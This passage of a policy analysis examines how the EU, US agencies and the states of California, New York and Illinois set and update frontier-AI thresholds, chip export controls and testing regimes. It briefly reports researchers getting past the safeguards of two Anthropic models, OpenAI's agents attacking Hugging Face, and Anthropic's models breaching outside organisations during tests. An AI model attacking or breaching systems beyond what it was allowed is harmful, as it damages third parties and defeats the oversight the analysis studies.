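The most charitable explanation is that the Commission thought no change was needed yet. Officials could designate a capable model below 10²⁵ FLOP and accept a developer's argument that a weak one above it posed no systemic risk. The number of developers was manageable. Models on the market before August 2025, which include nearly everything on Epoch's list, do not have to comply until August 2027. If the purpose is to cover the newest models, a threshold that is too low still covers almost all of them. Its main drawback is unnecessary work for developers of older or weaker models.

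This is a reasonable case for waiting, and it may be right, but it becomes less convincing over time because designating and exempting models individually takes more work as their number grows. The DEA had the same difficulty when it tried to ban fentanyl variants one at a time.

The public evidence does not show which of these explanations mattered most. Competing pressures and weak evidence about the right number seem to me more important than the procedure, which needed only about five months. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission deliberately kept 10²⁵ or simply did not act, and Article 51(3) does not require it to give reasons for making no change.

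## United States agencies and frontier AI since 2022

Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so American officials lacked the European Commission's clear power to change a threshold and relied on older statutes and presidential orders. They still acted more often than the Commission, which left its threshold unchanged, and once acted within three days of a model's release. They or their successors reversed much of this work within months.

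### A reporting rule that never took effect

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Biden told the Commerce Department to make developers report on their largest training runs, and to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" which models the requirement covered. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that until Commerce set its own definition, the reporting threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

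The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, published its proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order. According to AGORA's summary (2024), companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if they were training models or acquiring computing clusters above set thresholds. The threshold for general-purpose models was still 10²⁶ operations.

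Keeping the threshold may have been right, because Grok-3, probably the first model above it, was still five months away. But officials spent those ten months on a reporting requirement, about the lightest duty an agency can impose, and did not have to decide what developers must do to make a model safe.

Comments closed on 11 October, according to FR Tracker's page on the proposal (2024). On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order. The bureau had not issued a final rule by then, and none appears to have followed. It had published the proposal a little over four months earlier, and the quickest case GAO followed took about six months.

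Commerce still got some of the information. *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, mentions that the department had already collected answers from major developers through a mandatory survey under the same order. A survey is cruder than a standing rule, but officials could send one without first proposing it and answering comments.

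A faster bureau could have finished the rule in time, but speed would have helped less than it seems, because a president had ordered the rule and the next president could cancel that order without Congress. If Congress had put the reporting duty in a statute, Trump could not have revoked it, although his officials could have set the threshold very high or failed to enforce the duty.

### Chip rules

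American officials have had much more freedom over exports of AI chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of the Commerce Department's export decisions from notice and comment, and from the usual court review of agency decisions, so the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can publish a rule and put it into force almost at once.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Companies need a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China |
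| October 2023 | The bureau rewrites the limits to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall below them |
| January 2025 | The "diffusion rule" extends licensing to most of the world, with caps for many countries |
| April 2025 | Commerce requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fall below the 2023 limits |
| May 2025 | Commerce withdraws the diffusion rule |
| July 2025 | Nvidia says officials have promised to license the H20 |
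| December 2025 | The government agrees to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much faster chip |
| November 2026 | An interim rule restricts Chinese developers' use of rented chips abroad |

The 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a score of 4,800 for calculating speed, which officials worked out by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both, with a score of 4,992 and a rate of 600 gigabytes a second.

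About a month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800. It calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, so it needed no licence. The H800, a similar version of the newer H100, followed in 2023.

Commerce took a year to close the gap. In October 2023 it dropped the data-exchange condition, which brought both chips under the rule. It also limited performance relative to a chip's size, so that exporters could not get round the rule by selling larger numbers of small, dense chips. The bureau waived the usual 30-day wait before the new limits took effect, but Chinese developers had already been buying the chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s.

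The agency was fast by the standards of American rulemaking but still about twelve times slower than the company it was regulating. Nvidia could pick whichever published limit was easiest to fall below, while officials had to find out what Nvidia had done, decide whether it mattered and work out a measure that would be harder to avoid.

Nvidia's next response was the H20, which scored 2,368, about half the limit, but could read data from its own memory faster than the H100 could. Memory speed matters a great deal when a model is generating answers, and reasoning models do much of their computation at that stage. The limits were based on processing power, which was becoming a worse guide to a chip's usefulness as developers' methods changed. Commerce did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025. Nvidia then warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion, mostly for chips and commitments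 it could no longer use. Three months later, it said that officials had promised to grant the licences.

The diffusion rule lasted an even shorter time. The bureau issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. Commerce announced on 13 May that it was withdrawing the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

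According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), after the government agreed to H200 sales, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. The buyers included two firms that the Pentagon now classes as Chinese military companies. No deliveries had begun by that date, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending H200s to China.

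An H200 scores about 15,800 on Commerce's measure, more than three times the 2023 limit and over six times the score of an H20. The government kept the licence requirement, but officials became willing to approve Nvidia's sales of the chip. A threshold can therefore stay in the rules after it has stopped preventing anything, and a study of changes to the number alone would not show this.

The October 2023 revision is a fair example of what supporters of delegation hope for, since officials noticed that a measure had failed and replaced it. The reversals of 2025 had little to do with new technical knowledge. Some of them reflect political control working as it should, because voters had elected a president who disliked the earlier rules. But officials under the same president tightened the limits in April, relaxed them in July and much further in December. These changes do not fit Callander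 and Krehbiel's model, in which both factions gain because the agency keeps aiming at the same target.

Legislators have begun to respond as they did over supercomputers in 1997. Lau and colleagues report that by November 2026 members of both parties wanted to write chip limits into the annual defence bill. Doing so would take back some of the agencies' discretion.

### The order to Anthropic

The fastest federal action on a frontier model came in June 2026. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on a Tuesday. At 5.21 p.m. that Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to keep all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using them. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company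 could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had sent such letters about chips fairly regularly, but never one this broad. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

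Officials were apparently reacting to an American company's warning that researchers had got past the models' safeguards and reached their full hacking abilities. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reported Anthropic's position that the flaws were minor, that other public models could find the same software bugs, and that the letter did not explain the concern in detail. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but Commerce published no evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether it had contained a danger in three days or shut down two models over a minor problem.

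On 26 June Commerce let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the export controls that it had imposed 18 days earlier on Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

The legal basis was weak. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that one rule Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in a few named countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. It also questions whether using a model counts as exporting it, because someone who types a question and reads the reply never receives the model's weights or source code, and the bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce could respond that a foreign rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a technique known as distillation.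 The essay finds this unconvincing, since the bureau does not treat ordinary software as source code merely because a skilled person could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

Officials might have had a stronger legal basis if they had kept the diffusion rule, which would have created an export category for model weights. They had withdrawn it a year earlier without replacing its provisions on models. Even that category would not clearly have covered people who only used a model over the internet.

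This episode gives supporters of delegation a good argument. Just Security suggests that Commerce may have only one-off private orders to use unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules. If that is right, unelected officials will still make these decisions when agencies are refused rulemaking power, but they will improvise with a statute that Congress wrote for something else, in secret and against one company at a time. An agency with a proper mandate would have had to publish a general rule and give reasons for it, though it could hardly have done so in three days. A statute could allow both general rules and emergency orders that lapse after a few weeks unless officials publish their reasons.

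### Voluntary testing and a secret threshold

Most federal work on frontier models has depended on companies agreeing to it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute under Biden. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised it. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renewed earlier agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments.

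The body is also easy to interfere with. Tom's Hardware reports that the administration pushed out a new director, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, four days after he started. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the government.

That same month the administration was reportedly considering a much stronger measure, which would have made developers get government clearance before releasing certain models (National Law Review, 2026). The president's economic adviser compared the plan to the approval of new drugs. Trump instead signed an order on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directing officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.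 An abandoned draft had specified 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Under the order's terms, its section on frontier models cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. Commerce sent the letter to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

The order also created a threshold based on hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence and protects secret government systems, uses a classified test of this ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." This avoids the problem with training compute because the test measures something close to the danger itself. The director seems free to change the threshold at any time after consulting a few colleagues, a freedom few officials have.

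Publishing the test might show attackers what to try and let developers train their models to fall just below the threshold. But secrecy prevents anyone outside government from telling whether the director has set the threshold well or changed it for a good reason. This matters less because crossing the threshold places no legal duty on a model's developer.

Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the scheme. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was ready, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. An earlier presidential deadline was less effective. In December 2025 Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify burdensome state AI laws, but National Law Review reported in May that the department still had not finished.

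Nobody outside the meetings could judge the testing scheme officials had produced, because the government had not published it as of September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that the scheme covers only closed models, not those whose weights anyone can download, and that no single official was in charge of it. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies had no real room to refuse once the White House decided a model was a security risk. Events in June support her view. On the same day that Commerce relaxed the Anthropic order, OpenAI released its next models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

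### After the July attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during tests. Visible incidents like these usually push governments to act.

On 29 September, eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the first new federal commitment since the attack. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments: internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. The companies promised to do this whether or not the law required it. The text adds only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations"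 later.

The federal government appears to have issued no binding rule on frontier models by 1 December, twenty weeks after the attack. Commerce issued a binding rule on 16 November, but it covered renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, a loophole Chinese developers had been using for years.

Twenty weeks is not long for an American rule, and Congress had not told any agency to write one. The lack of a rule is therefore poor evidence that agencies are slow, and better evidence of what happens without a mandate. The European AI Office had a mandate, and it sent its first formal demands for information within four weeks of gaining the power to enforce them.

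One plan for a more permanent body was already circulating. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that American stockbrokers fund and must obey, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan three days later. Companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States.

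Such a body might update its rules faster than an ordinary agency. FINRA writes its own rules and sends most changes to the SEC. After publishing a change, the SEC has at most 240 days to approve or reject it. If the SEC misses the deadline, the change counts as approved. This resembles tacit acceptance in the shipping treaties, because delay by the supervisor favours the new rule. But the 240 days do not include the time FINRA spends writing the change.

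Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom used to advise federal agencies on AI, think a testing body's design matters more than which existing institution it copies. They compare a testing body funded by developers to the credit-rating agencies that took money from the firms they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. They want funding from outside the industry for writing standards, and guaranteed access to models, which companies can now grant or refuse case by case. They also doubt that anyone can yet certify a model as safe. They would check a company's processes and keep monitoring its systems, because a test result may no longer hold after the model changes.

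### What the courts would allow

If Congress gave an agency power over frontier models, three legal doctrines would limit how far officials could adapt the rules. A narrow power to change a threshold would be the most likely to be upheld under those doctrines.

From 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means, though an agency may still persuade them.

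*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the difference with electric motors. Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department decided that these included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. In 2011 the court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's reading. Today a court would choose the better of the two readings, so the department would be more likely to lose.

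An AI agency would have the same problem if a statute regulated "frontier models" without specifying who decides which models count. Congress can avoid it by requiring the agency to set the compute threshold and allowing the agency to revise it. *Loper Bright* does not stop an agency from using a power that Congress has expressly given it.

The major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress for a step of great economic or political importance. The same paper describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets the Department of Commerce define the "technical conditions" that make a model subject to licensing. Commerce uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a test of capabilities after developers find a way to build very capable models with little compute. A sceptical court might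 hold that Congress had not clearly authorised such a large extension of licensing, even though the law's wording seems broad enough to allow it.

The nondelegation doctrine limits how much power Congress may delegate to agencies. A statute needs only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws for violating the doctrine only twice, both times in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued for a stricter test, under which Congress would make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies to fill in details. The court declined to tighten the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) by six votes to three.

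| Power in the statute | *Loper Bright* | Major questions | Nondelegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise or lower a compute threshold for a stated purpose | Survives | Probably survives, unless a change brings in a large part of the industry | Survives |
| Define "frontier model" by any technical conditions | Survives if Congress says so expressly | At risk if the agency adopts a new measure and greatly widens the law | Survives now, but might not under a stricter test |
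| No express power, only a general duty to regulate | Doubtful | Very doubtful for any large step | Depends on the guidance in the statute |

The power to change only a compute threshold is the safest in court but would help least with reasoning models, because the agency could not switch to another measure when compute ranks models in the wrong order. The chip rules needed a change of measure within a year. Congress could reduce this difficulty by listing several measures in the statute, such as compute, tested capabilities and a developer's spending, and specifying what danger the agency should use them to track. Officials would then have express permission to switch between them. But legislators would have to identify the right measures in advance, and the difficulty of doing that is what led people to propose delegation.

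### Who could dismiss the regulators

Congress has less power to decide who controls the agency. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal without cause, and Congress later relied on that precedent to create many other commissions. In 2020 the court refused the same protection to the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The court then removed that protection from FTC commissioners in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

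After that ruling, the president could almost certainly dismiss the leaders of an AI agency for changing a threshold or for refusing to change it. Congress could still protect officials from legislators, though not from the president, by giving the agency money that does not depend on yearly votes. The Supreme Court upheld this kind of funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2024.

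A private AI standards body modeled on FINRA would probably not avoid the effects of the ruling. The president does not appoint FINRA's governors and cannot directly dismiss them, but courts have accepted private regulators on condition that a public agency stays in charge. In *Consumers' Research* the court allowed a private company to help run a telecommunications fund because the Federal Communications Commission made the final decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI standards body would probably need a similar supervisor. If the president disliked a new threshold, he could press the supervising officials to reject it and dismiss them if they refused.

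## Laws designed to keep pace with less delegation

The US president can now dismiss almost anyone who sets an AI threshold for the federal government, which gives legislators a reason to make more of the decision themselves. They can still keep the law from becoming outdated, for example by writing a definition that changes with the technology or by adding an expiry date. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws since September 2025, and none lets an agency change the compute threshold.

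### Definitions that adjust themselves

In 2024 the drafters of SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, tried to write a definition that would never need updating. The version the state Senate passed in May covered every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the bill also covered any model trained with enough computation that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" on commonly used benchmarks compared with a 10²⁶ FLOP model of 2024.

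If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer in 2026 could match that 2024 model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The bill would have covered the new model immediately, without a vote or a regulation. The developer would have judged first whether its model qualified, and a court could later have disagreed.

No agency could react faster than that, but developers would have had trouble applying the definition. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 would meet the definition if efficiency had tripled each year but not if it had only doubled, and Anson Ho's estimate allows for both rates. Developers would also have had hardly anything to compare the model with, because they had probably released no notable model above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2024. A model can also have a mediocre general benchmark score and still be dangerously good at one thing, such as designing pathogens.

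Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a law applies only to models with dangerous properties, developers have a reason not to look for those properties. The May text partly avoided this problem by basing coverage on what people could reasonably expect of a model, so a company could not have escaped the law simply by declining to test.

Officials could make such a definition easier to use by publishing the equivalent compute figure each year. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that under a federal law with similar wording, companies could challenge the figure in court unless Congress expressly told an agency to set it.

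The May definition tracked a fixed level of capability, so it would have covered more models every year. Legislators who care mainly about unfamiliar models could borrow from the Toxic Substances Control Act, which the same paper describes. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies have made in the United States, and any chemical not on it counts as new and needs clearance. Models could similarly leave the frontier category once officials understood them. But someone would have to decide when that had happened, which would be about as hard as choosing a new threshold.

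After companies and others objected that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the capability test. The final text let California's Government Operations Agency reset the compute threshold starting on 1 January 2027. If the agency did nothing, the threshold would stay at 10²⁶ FLOP.

The agency could not change the bill's $100 million cost condition, which a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP already met in 2024. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to cover cheaper, more efficient models, the cost condition would still have excluded most of them, so its power to change the threshold was useful mainly for raising it.

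Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

### Advice without power

California did enact *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has fixed definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the compute the developer later uses to refine it. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or started to train such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

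By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether and how to change these definitions. The department must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would cover its model, whether outsiders could check this, and whether the test is simple. If federal law has adopted a definition, the department must follow it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

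The legislators also decided whether the threshold should follow the newest models or a fixed level of danger, a question the European Union left open. They told the department to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Elsewhere in the act, they acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that these might need additional legislation. The department's advice should therefore usually be to raise the threshold, while elected members decide whether to extend the law to older or smaller models.

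If the department reports every January and the legislature adopts its advice by September, the new definition would normally take effect the next January, a year after the report. It would be two years out of date by the time its replacement took effect. For a law aimed at the frontier, the main drawback of that delay is unnecessary paperwork for companies with older or weaker models, which seems tolerable.

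This assumes that legislators act on the advice every year. If they ignore it, the old number stays. The first report is not due until 1 January 2027, so nobody yet knows how they will respond.

### What New York and Illinois let an agency change

New York and Illinois copied California's two figures, 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million, and most of its wording. The laws differ in what each state's officials may do.

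| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' first advice on updates | By January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Rulemaking power | To recognise equivalent federal rules | General power to implement the act | No general power |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

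The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* set up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the office may adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". Those rules cannot override the statute, so the office could not change the act's compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP.

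The office might still have a good deal of influence. The act does not mention the compute that developers use to generate artificial training data, so the office might be able to decide whether to count it. Large developers must also describe "in detail" how they handle ten subjects, from cybersecurity to the internal use of their models. A rule on how much detail is enough could come close to creating a new duty.

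The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives less power to the state's emergency management agency, which designs the disclosure forms, collects fees to cover its costs, receives incident reports and recommends updates. A separate bill, *HB4705*, provided for rulemaking by the Attorney General, but SB 315 has no similar provision.

All three states also let officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reporting. In Illinois, it can apply to the whole act, provided the federal rule also requires independent audits. If a federal agency revised its rule, developers would follow the new version without any vote in the state, until state officials decided it was no longer equivalent. The states would in effect be delegating to a federal agency, but only once a suitable federal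 rule exists.

### Triggers based on the company

The three states use the $500 million condition to spare smaller companies some duties. A company with less revenue that trains a frontier model must publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents, but it does not have to publish a safety framework, which explains how a large developer handles catastrophic risks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use the company's characteristics for a different purpose, to avoid measuring models at all. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The legislature sets the figure, and a developer's accounts and budget determine whether the developer is covered.

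Proponents of a threshold based on a company's spending expect it to need far fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the models do. Legislators without technical training can also understand a company's spending more easily than its training methods. A law based on spending can also address dangers that do not come from a single model, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or the combined effect of many small models working together.

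The state laws get only some of these advantages. A large developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models, which still means models above 10²⁶ FLOP, so a company could leave out a small but very capable reasoning model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a compromise that would avoid this by giving any developer that trained one model above 10²⁶ FLOP duties covering all its risky activities.

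Thresholds based on revenue and research spending can also cover different companies. A start-up that spent $2 billion of its investors' money on research and sold nothing would be well above Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold, but it would not be a large developer under California's law. A company whose revenue first passed $500 million in February would not become a large developer under that law until the following January.

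A developer might try to escape the rules by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that such a scheme would be hard to hide in an industry with so few leading firms. The state laws likewise add affiliates' revenue together.

The more serious weakness is that a trigger for big companies misses everyone else. If a group with $20 million could train a model that helped people make biological weapons, none of these company thresholds would cover that group. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this problem. They suggest society would need to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and they doubt that strict controls on possessing powerful models would work without close international cooperation.

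### Expiry dates and votes on agency changes

Legislators can also leave the details to an agency for now and ensure that the subject comes back to them. The sunset clauses that Dickinson and Frazier recommend do this on a fixed date, but their effect depends on what expires if legislators don't vote. If developers' duties expire, a company that dislikes them only has to delay the renewal to escape them. If only the agency's power to update the rules expires, the last threshold stays in force and goes out of date.

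A legislature could instead make stricter duties begin on the expiry date, so that developers would also want a vote. The approaching August 2026 deadline for the EU's high-risk rules had a similar effect.

An expiry date alone cannot keep a compute threshold current, because the threshold can be badly out of date well before a three-year sunset.

A legislature could also let an agency propose changes that take effect only if the legislature approves them. The REINS Act, which the House of Representatives has passed several times but has never become law, would treat major federal rules this way. Updating AI thresholds this way would add the legislature's delay to the agency's, unless the statute guaranteed a prompt vote.

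A quicker method, used in the EU's AI Act, is to let a change take effect unless legislators object. Congress cannot easily copy this because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house cannot cancel an executive decision on its own. Both houses must pass a resolution and send it to the president, who will usually veto one that overturns his own officials' work.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives resolutions to overturn agency rules a faster route through the Senate. Congress has used it mostly after a change of president, as it did against the ergonomics standard in 2001. After Congress rejects a rule, the agency may not issue another that is substantially the same unless a new statute authorizes it. That restriction would work badly for compute thresholds, because if Congress rejected a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, officials could not be sure whether 2 × 10²⁵ was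 different enough.

Congress found a better arrangement for closing military bases, where nearly every member had a local interest to defend. Between 1988 and 2005, five commissions each drew up a list of bases to close. Each list took effect unless Congress rejected it as a whole, and Congress never did.

California could treat its yearly advice on AI definitions the same way, which would be quick but would amount to delegation. It could also promise a yes-or-no vote on the advice within 60 days. That would guarantee time in the legislature's schedule but would not resolve members' disagreements.

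### Broad duties and private verifiers

A law needs fewer updates if legislators write a broad duty and let somebody else work out what it requires. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid causing mass casualties or very large financial damage. Judges could have interpreted "reasonable care" in light of the latest safety methods, but usually only after harm had occurred.

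SB 53 leaves most of the detail to the companies. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it identifies dangerous capabilities, when it uses outside evaluators, and which changes to a model are big enough to need a new public report. It must review the framework at least once a year and can revise it at any time, but it must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. New York and Illinois have nearly identical provisions.

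This is probably the fastest way to update rules under any of these laws, but it lets companies weaken their frameworks as quickly as they strengthen them. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, by up to $1 million per violation in California, but the act does not clearly let officials penalise a developer whose framework is complete but too lenient.

The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 do not entirely fill that gap. They cannot have a financial stake in the developer, and the developer cannot tie their pay to the result. But their main job is to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, including its own framework, so a developer whose framework sets a dangerously high threshold could pass. In California, the State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 shows that legislators considered requiring yearly audits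 from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require them.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed giving private verifiers much more responsibility. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), she and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, suggested that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government could revoke the licence of one that failed.

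A private regulator could change its tests in days, but the government needs to see results before it can tell a good regulator from a bad one. It can use accident rates to judge a regulator of cars, but years without an AI catastrophe prove very little. A regulator that depended on AI developers for its income might also win customers by being lenient, and the government might not find out until something went badly wrong.

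SB 813, which a California senator introduced in 2025, was a voluntary version of this idea. As introduced, it would have let the state's Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and it would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The certifiers would have decided what counted as safe enough. Developers with the riskiest practices could have chosen not to seek certification, but they would have gone without that protection.

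Public supervisors can also apply broad duties. Bank examiners judge whether a bank is managing its risks safely, so they can respond to a new kind of lending without waiting for a new rule. Much of what they tell banks is confidential, so voters and legislators have trouble checking their judgment. Examiners, auditors and company staff use discretion that an agency would otherwise use when writing rules. The agency, however, would have to publish its rules and answer comments on them.

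### How quickly the states acted

The states' own record is some of the best evidence against the premise that legislatures take years.

| Law | Introduced | Signed | Safety frameworks required from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 27 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 24 January 2025; AI text filed 11 May 2026 | 6 July 2026 | January 2028 |

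The dates in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) show that the California and New York bills each took just under nine months from introduction to signature. New York's legislature passed its bill in eleven weeks, and the governor signed it six months later.

Illinois senators filed the first amendment with the AI provisions on 11 May 2026. Both houses had passed the bill by 29 May, with no votes against it in the House and five in the Senate. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* dates the governor's signature to 6 July, eight weeks after that amendment. The bill as a whole took more than seventeen months, but LegiScan's *IL SB0315* gives its original title as "BUSINESS-TECH", which suggests that the first version was a placeholder.

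New York also replaced its law before it took effect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, fourteen weeks after she signed the original. The replacement repealed all of the earlier text. A legislature can therefore rewrite a frontier AI law faster than American agencies usually finish a significant rule, at least when its members and the governor agree on the changes.

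These laws passed quickly partly because each legislature could build on earlier work. California had spent most of 2024 on SB 1047, and counting that bill, the state took almost twenty months to go from first proposal to law. New York and Illinois then borrowed California's definitions and shortened the deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois added audits. This is a useful way to update the law without an agency, since each state can improve on the last.

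The states copied the threshold unchanged, however. President Biden's order had used 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023, and Illinois adopted the same number in July 2026. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, developers could by then match a 2023 model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using about a nineteenth of the compute. None of the states had to work out a new threshold to pass its law, so their speed is weak evidence that a legislature could keep a threshold up to date.

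Legislators also gave companies plenty of time to comply. Illinois does not require large developers to publish a framework until almost twenty months after senators filed the AI text. In New York, the wait from introduction is 21 months. An agency could have set equally generous dates, but these delays mean that the laws did not provide protection quickly even though legislators passed them quickly.

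### Congress in 2026

Members of Congress produced two main proposals in the middle of the year. One, the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft released in June, combined its rulemaking powers with a three-year expiry. The expiry would bring Congress back to the subject during the next presidential term, when members could consider what officials had done.

The FRONTIER Act, from July, would give a Commerce Department office more lasting power over thresholds and safety frameworks. Minimum requirements for the frameworks would correct the main weakness of the state laws.

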